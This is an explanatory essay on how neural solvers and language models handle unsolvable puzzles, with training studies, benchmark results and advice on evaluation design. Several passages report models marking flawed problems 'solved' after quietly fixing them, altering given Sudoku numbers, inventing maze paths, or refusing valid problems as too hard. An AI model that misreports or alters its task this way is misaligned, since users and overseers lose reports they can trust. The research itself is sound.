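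*River Crossing Problems* (2018) analyzes a small case of a closely related puzzle, in which cannibals may not outnumber missionaries on a bank. With four of each and a boat for two, there are 26 safe states, which form six sets with no crossings between them. Four of the sets contain one state each, and the other two contain eleven each. The start is in one of the larger sets and the goal is in the other, so the puzzle has no solution. Every crossing can be reversed, so these sets are orbits, like those of the cube.

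The prompt in *The Illusion of Thinking* asked for a list of boat moves, a format with no place to say that the puzzle with six pairs was impossible. The test therefore could not show whether any model had noticed this. The failures on five or fewer pairs still count, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the experiment with only those versions.

### How training can discourage refusal

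Reinforcement training has a model write many attempts at a problem and rewards those that end in the right answer, which makes such attempts more likely. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao trained four open models this way on competition mathematics, then gave them problems that can't be answered, for example because a condition is missing or conflicts with reality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The other three refused 1% or less after training.

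Song and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Three of the models now refused between 79% and 85% of the same word problems. The fourth and smallest refused only 4%, and needed 30% of its training problems to be unanswerable before it learned to refuse. Refusal also carried over to factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens live. Accuracy fell by five percentage points or less on most sets of answerable problems, but by as much as ten on one set of 40 competition problems.

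The reward rule explains the effect. It gives 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Let p be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and ε the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. On average,

an attempt earns (1 − p)ε, and a refusal earns p.

If every training problem is answerable, the probability p that a problem is unanswerable is 0, so refusing earns nothing and even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed earns slightly more on average. If some problems are unanswerable, refusing earns more than attempting when p is above ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. For a model that solves half of the answerable problems, this threshold is one third. Only a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, so refusing everything would have scored badly, and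 a model had to distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones to do well.

However, training on solvable problems alone does not always suppress refusal. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on number puzzles, mazes, path-finding problems and competition mathematics, including 441 unsolvable problems. In training, they rewarded models for correctly calling a problem unsolvable and, in some runs, deducted half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The table gives the share of unsolvable problems that each model recognized.

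| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| Solvable problems only | 4.1% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Solvable problems only, false claims penalized | not run | 44.4% | 4.2% |
| Both sorts, false claims penalized | 46.3% | 81.5% | 74.2% |

Without the penalty, a false claim that a problem is unsolvable scores 0, the same as a wrong solution, so a model loses nothing by making the claim about problems it can't solve. This may be why the Qwen models kept making it, though it doesn't explain why they made it more often. With the penalty, a false claim scores lower than a wrong solution, and if every training problem is solvable, the claim can only lose points. All three models did better when the training included both solvable and unsolvable problems.

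### What current models do

A language model given an impossible problem can correctly refuse, invent a solution, solve an altered problem, or keep trying until it hits a limit. The best evidence on the newest models comes from engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other differs in a single number or assumption and describes something that can't exist, such as a beam that carries more than the load at which it collapses. Two independent numerical methods confirmed each answer and each impossibility. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be impossible, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

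Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, although it solved 19 of the benchmark's 25 valid problems. GPT-5.5 solved only 16 of the valid problems but rejected 28 of the impossible ones, so skill at solving problems does not guarantee that a model will recognize impossible ones.

Thirteen of the 14 models together made 279 rejections, of which 275 named the planted flaw. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Counting only the rejected impossible problems would have ranked it above Opus 4.8.

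Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those cases, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still reported the original as "solved", so a program that reads only the status would miss the flaw. Most of these 11 cases involved a beam on a bed that can push up but not pull down. In one of them, the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the gauge reading in the problem is 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge, and gave the solution for a beam that lifts.

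The choice of status words also affected the results. In a second round, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 problems, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model had changed or its results vary that much. When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30. But Opus 4.8 then solved only 19 of the valid problems, down from 24. Refusal rates from tests with different answer formats are therefore hard to compare.

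Invented solutions were common among models that didn't reason before answering. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, showed models pictures of mazes, some without a path to the goal. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 claimed a path in 25 of 28 such mazes. With a medium amount of reasoning it did so in 6, and the newer GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a path existed in 99 of 100 mazes, including solvable ones. The models typically wrote the maze out as a text grid and tried paths one by one. This can prove that no path exists in these mazes, which have at most 169 squares inside the border.

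The method becomes unreliable when the search is too large to fit. On ten 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the three without a path, but it also declared a fourth impossible, although that maze had a 41-step path.

Older models showed the same weakness when used as planning agents. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) deliberately used models that don't do long reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. They recognized that the task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks, and 13 of those 32 runs were on a single task, in which a robot has no gripper that can pick up a ball. They wrongly gave up in only 1 of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step and missed that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten runs ended with an illegal action. Nobody seems to have repeated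 the test with current models.

Endless attempts are best documented on puzzles that do have solutions. An October 2026 appendix to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 of 50 very hard Sudokus. GPT-6 Astra gave no answer on 6 of them and GPT-6.1 Sol on 11, because of errors at the service provider after up to 52 minutes. A few of the wrong answers changed a number printed in the puzzle, which is another way of solving an altered problem. So a current model reaching its output limit is no more evidence that a puzzle is impossible than a cube solver reaching its move limit.

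### The 8-puzzle test

Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model on a cube with a twisted corner or an unsolvable 15-puzzle. The closest test, by Peng and colleagues, used 87 solvable and 100 unsolvable 8-puzzle boards. It dates from December 2025, so the models it tested are about a year old.

| Model | Solvable boards solved | Unsolvable boards recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 28.9% | 98% |
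| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.6% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B after their training | 26.4% | 15.8% |

The three strongest models recognized unsolvable boards far more often than they solved solvable ones. This makes sense if they used the parity rule. On a three-by-three board read row by row, every slide either leaves the number of inversions (pairs of tiles in the wrong order) the same or changes it by 2. The usual goal has no inversions, so a board with an odd number of them can't be solved. Applying the rule means checking 28 pairs, while a solution can take up to 31 moves.

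A model that calls most boards unsolvable would also score well in the right-hand column. GPT-5.1 failed on 71% of the solvable boards, and the scores don't show how many of those failures were wrong move lists and how many were false claims that no solution exists. In the same study, untrained Qwen3-1.7B correctly called 85.6% of the unsolvable easy mazes unsolvable but solved none of the solvable ones. Many other tests leave out unsolvable puzzles. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used the parity rule to discard unsolvable 8-puzzles before testing.

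### How far the comparison with a cube solver goes

Language models resemble cube solvers most closely in their training. Both get no reward for recognizing unsolvable problems if they train only on solvable ones. Adding a modest number of unsolvable examples can correct much of this, but the improvement may not extend to every kind of puzzle. Qwen3-4B's training included unsolvable mazes and number puzzles but no sliding puzzles, and the model still failed to recognize 84% of the unsolvable 8-puzzles because it had not learned to check their parity.

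Language models can't be compared directly with DeepCubeA because they may already know about the puzzle. DeepCubeA started from the moves and the solved state, whereas a language model has read about puzzles. The 15-puzzle with the 14 and 15 swapped is standard teaching material, and *Group Theory in School Mathematics?* (2026) describes a lesson that uses a checkerboard coloring to derive the complete condition for solving the 15-puzzle. River crossings are just as familiar. According to *LLM+AL* (2025), John McCarthy's 1998 list of variations notes that a boat for three is enough for five missionaries and five cannibals but not for six of each. A model that correctly rejects such a puzzle may be recalling a published result, applying a rule it has read, or working out the impossibility itself, and its answer alone doesn't show which.

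A cube solver cannot alter the problem it is given, because its program fixes the legal moves and the goal. In the twisted-cube experiment, Douglas and Fraser-Taliente changed the goal when they chose eight nearly solved cubes as targets. A language model might make a similar change without being asked, by solving everything except the twisted corner and reporting success. If it also explained that one corner was twisted, a reader could check this by adding up eight numbers, one for each corner, whereas a cube solver that runs out of moves gives no explanation to check.

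## What an evaluation can and cannot detect

The usual test of a cube solver scrambles solved cubes with legal moves, then measures the share of cubes solved and the average length of the solutions. In June 2026 the AI company Sakana asked language models to write a complete cube-solving program in one attempt, and tested each program this way on 300 scrambled cubes (*Sakana Fugu Technical Report*, 2026). Both of Sakana's models wrote programs that solved every cube, while the programs from two of the three competing models crashed before solving any.

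A test that contains only solvable cubes doesn't measure what a program does with unsolvable ones. Two programs that solve every solvable cube with the same moves would both score 100%, even if, on a cube with a twisted corner, one stops with an error message and the other turns faces forever.

### How benchmarks generate puzzles and count failures

DeepCubeA was tested only on cubes scrambled from the solved state, and it has no way to report failure. As Agostinelli and colleagues describe it, the search ends only when it takes the solved cube from its queue. On a cube made unsolvable by a twisted corner, it would run until the computer's memory was full. Visitors to the program's website can't try this, because they can only scramble the on-screen cube by turning its faces.

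Ready-made software for training and comparing agents has the same limitation. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides 22 environments, simulated tasks that supply a starting position and respond to an agent's moves. The cube environment scrambles a solved cube, gives a reward of 1 for solving it and 0 otherwise, and measures the share of cubes solved. The sliding-tile environment applies "random swaps" to a solved five-by-five puzzle. Each swap presumably slides a tile into the gap, so every board is solvable. If the swaps exchanged any two tiles, about half the boards would be unsolvable. The score might not reveal this because it is the proportion of tiles in the right place. An agent could get all but two tiles right on an unsolvable board and score above 90%.

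In *PUZZLES*, Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) built environments from 40 logic puzzles in the programmer Simon Tatham's collection. In one of them, Same Game, the player clears a grid by removing groups of same-colored squares. Users can switch off the guarantee that every grid has a solution, but Estermann and colleagues left it on. They ran each trained agent on 1,000 random puzzles and ended every run after 10,000 steps, with a reward of 0 if the puzzle was still unsolved.

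The average number of steps is reported alongside the share of puzzles solved, but it covers only successful runs. On five-by-five Same Game, the agents MuZero and DreamerV3 needed 184 and 527 steps on average. But MuZero solved only 4.9% of the grids, while DreamerV3 solved 30.2% and random moves solved 32.1%. In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, a search with no distance estimate solved only 2% of the 2×2×2 test cubes but had a perfect score for solution length, because the few solutions it found were all as short as possible.

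Averages over successful runs leave out unsolvable puzzles altogether. The success rate does include them, but it counts every failure the same way.

### Four ways to fail

A solver that fails may have stopped close to the goal, repeated a loop, wandered without getting closer, or still been getting closer when it reached its limit. To tell these apart, a tester needs a log of every position the solver visited, the network's estimate for each, the number of pieces out of place, and the reason the run ended.

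| Behavior | What the log contains | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Halting beside the goal | The solver ends the run itself, before the limit, with few pieces out of place | A run that a check for nearly solved positions ended from outside |
| Looping | The same sequence of positions repeats until the limit | A network with a memory that circles while it computes |
| Wandering | The positions keep changing, but the estimates show no lasting fall | A very long solution, like the 449-move average of the greedy CRTR solver |
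| Running out of budget | The estimates are still falling at the limit | An unsolvable cube on its way to a nearly solved position |

On the smallest sliding puzzle, greedy play from the same unsolvable position can loop or wander, depending on how the program breaks ties. A success rate counts both as "unsolved".

A repeated position is not enough to identify a loop. In a puzzle with only twelve reachable positions, any run of twelve or more moves visits some position twice, even if the moves are random. To show a loop, the log has to contain a repeating sequence, and if the network has a memory, that has to repeat too. Rerunning the solver with twice the limit also helps, because a loop continues unchanged, while a solver that was close to a solution may find it.

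The PUZZLES software can end a run when the agent returns to the same position too often. Estermann and colleagues tried this during training on a selection of harder puzzles. With a 100,000-step limit, ending runs after more than ten visits to one position raised DreamerV3's success rate from about 25% to 32%. With a 10,000-step limit, it made no real difference (26.1% against 26.8%). The software has one flag for completed runs and another for runs that ended early. A tester who keeps only these flags probably can't tell loops from time-outs.

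A beam search follows many paths at once, so its log should record, for each round, how many positions are new, the best estimate in the beam, and the fewest pieces out of place in any candidate.

### What a time-out is worth

Often there is no log, and we know only that the solver failed. What we can infer from this depends on how often the solver fails on solvable puzzles. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 of its test cubes. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

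Let f be the failure rate on solvable cubes and p the probability, before the run, that the cube is unsolvable. An unsolvable cube always leads to failure, so Bayes' rule gives

P(unsolvable, given a failure) = p / [ p + (1 − p) f ].

If a cube is equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable, and the solver fails on 0.3% of solvable cubes, a failure raises the probability that the cube is unsolvable to 99.7%. For a cube that someone has taken apart and reassembled at random, that probability starts at 11/12, and a failure raises it to 99.97%. If only one cube in a hundred is unsolvable, a failure raises it to just 77%, so nearly a quarter of failures could come from solvable cubes.

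The table applies the formula to several solvers. The PUZZLES figure is TRPO's average over all the puzzles. TRPO had the highest success rate of the three agents that Estermann and colleagues discuss. The network for the 2×2×2 cube could examine at most 1,000 positions per cube.

| Solver | Failure rate on solvable puzzles | Probability of unsolvable after a failure, even odds | Same, if 1 in 100 is unsolvable |
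|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | at most 0.3% | at least 99.7% | at least 77% |
| Flow network, beam width 8 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 39% |
| TRPO on PUZZLES | 29.2% | 77% | 3.3% |
| 2×2×2 network, 1,000 positions | 42% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Chervov network, greedy play | 100% | 50% | 1% |

On a very small puzzle, even random moves can give strong evidence that a position is unsolvable. Estermann and colleagues included the three-tile sliding puzzle, and random key presses solved every instance, in 54 presses on average. Theory predicts about 52, because a random walk around the ring of twelve positions takes 26 moves on average to reach the goal, and half of all key presses do nothing because no tile can slide that way. From a solvable position, the chance that 10,000 random presses would all miss the goal is less than 1 in 10^70, so such a failure would practically prove that the position is unsolvable.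 The two best trained agents needed only three moves on average. Testing them on all twelve unsolvable positions would take moments, but Estermann and colleagues report no such test.

The formula assumes that the cube in question is like the test cubes, but it could be unusually hard. Agostinelli and colleagues tried DeepCubeA on the three known cubes that are 26 moves from solved. It solved all three, in 19 seconds on average compared with 24 for ordinary test cubes. But three successes rule out only failure rates above 63% at the same confidence level. On the 15-puzzle, hard positions did take longer. The program generated 27.6 million positions on average to solve the 17 positions farthest from the goal, compared with 3.9 million for ordinary ones. A tester who set the limit at five times the ordinary average would have cut off many of these solvable puzzles.

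The program may also receive cubes differently in use than in testing, for example through a camera. If the camera misreads two stickers, the solver can fail on a solvable cube, and 1,000 successes on simulated scrambles don't help us estimate how often that happens. The paper on the 2×2×2 network similarly limits its guarantee to cases where the scrambles used to adjust the network cover the positions it will meet in use.

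### A test built from pairs

A better test would compare each solvable cube with nearly identical unsolvable ones. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, used this design for SAT problems, logic problems in which the task is to find true-or-false values for variables that meet every condition in a list. They generated pairs of problems, one solvable and one not, that differed in a single "not" among about a thousand entries, and labeled them with a conventional solver. Without such pairs, a network might classify the problems by crude statistics and learn nothing about solving them.

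A tester can label Rubik's Cube positions as solvable or unsolvable without running a solver. The tester scrambles a solved cube and makes three copies, then twists one corner on the first, flips one edge on the second and swaps two edges on the third. Each change breaks one of the cube's three invariants, so all three copies are unsolvable. They differ from the scrambled original by three, two and four stickers.

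Each set should also include a solvable cube with a similarly small change, such as two flipped edges, because a small change can alter a solver's route even when the puzzle stays solvable. Routes also varied when Agostinelli and colleagues ran DeepCubeA on mirror images of its test cubes. A mirrored cube is exactly as far from solved as the original, and the mirrored solution solves it, but only 58.3% of the solutions were mirror images of the originals, and about 13% had a different length. A difference between a solver's results on a cube and on its twisted partner means little unless it is larger than this variation.

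The tester should fix the beam widths, number of rounds and time limit before running any unsolvable cube, and use the same limits for every cube. The test needs several beam widths because a very wide beam can hide a weakness in the network. In the twisted-corner experiment by Douglas and Fraser-Taliente, for example, the solver needed a much wider beam for twisted cubes than for ordinary ones.

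An evaluation should count each of the four behaviors separately for each type of defect, because the solve rate on unsolvable cubes is zero for every solver. It should also count false alarms, separately for hard and ordinary solvable cubes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one solvable cube in a thousand triggers a false alarm, the tester needs about 3,000 solvable cubes with no false alarms.

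The test should cover several kinds of solver, because a warning sign in a network that estimates distances may have no equivalent in one that predicts moves. Training each network several times would help separate the effect of its design from chance.

Most of the software already exists. Jumanji lets users write their own generator for starting positions, so adding a twisted corner should take little code. It also has a field for measurements that the agent cannot see, which could hold the four counts.

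### Checking first

The simplest remedy is to compute the invariants before starting the solver. If the input is correct, this check never rejects a solvable puzzle, and it saves the time the solver would spend searching for a solution that doesn't exist.

But the check has to cover all the invariants. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on cubes and other puzzles, and its program checks for impossible cubes by looking at the length of the description, the symbols and the number of stickers of each color. Any cube reassembled from its own pieces has nine stickers of each color, so every assembly would pass these checks, solvable or not. Adding only a check of the corner twist would let a third of the assemblies through, and three quarters of those would still be unsolvable.

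Somebody also has to know the invariants and prove that they are sufficient. No invariant can be sufficient for Sokoban, and nobody has found one that is for AK(3). A check in front of a solver also changes what an evaluation measures. If the program rejects every twisted cube before the network receives it, the results show that the check works but not how the network behaves on those cubes. That behavior still matters if the check has a bug or someone uses the network without it.

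### Learning to give up

One could also add a "no solution" action and train the solver to use it. The training set then needs correctly labeled unsolvable puzzles, and the reward must encourage giving up on those but not on hard solvable ones. A similar approach, rewarding language models for correct refusals, raised their refusal rates.

NeuroSAT, the network of Selsam and colleagues, shows how reliable a "no solution" answer might be. After training on millions of paired problems, it correctly classified 96% of the unsolvable test problems and 73% of the solvable ones. If half of all problems are unsolvable, about 78% of its "no solution" answers are right, compared with about 95% of its "solvable" answers. It never became confident that a problem had no solution. It answered "unsolvable" with low confidence until it found a solution, then switched to "solvable" with high confidence. It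 solved harder problems when it ran for longer, so its "no solution" answer means much the same as a time-out.

This result depends on the training data. Selsam and colleagues trained the same design on problems where every unsolvable case contained a small contradiction. This version learned to find the contradictions, and the researchers could read from its activations which variables were involved. This can make it easier to prove that the problem is unsolvable. An unsolvable cube also has a short proof, but the proof is a sum over all eight corners or all twelve edges, and such sums are hard for networks to learn. A cube solver trained to give up might therefore behave like NeuroSAT and give up whenever its search takes too long. An evaluation could detect this by checking for false alarms on hard solvable cubes.

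A readable formula, like those Ståhlberg and colleagues learn for dead ends, would be easier to check than a network's prediction, but learning one requires a version of the puzzle small enough to explore completely. For the cube, that could be the 2×2×2, which has only one of the three invariants, the corner twist. A formula learned on it could not detect a flipped edge, because the 2×2×2 has no edge pieces.

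Without an invariant or reliable labels, a solver can still report a third outcome, "not solved within this budget", along with its failure rate on solvable puzzles at the same budget. This takes almost no extra work, and anyone with a reasonable estimate of p can then use the formula above to calculate the probability that the puzzle has no solution.
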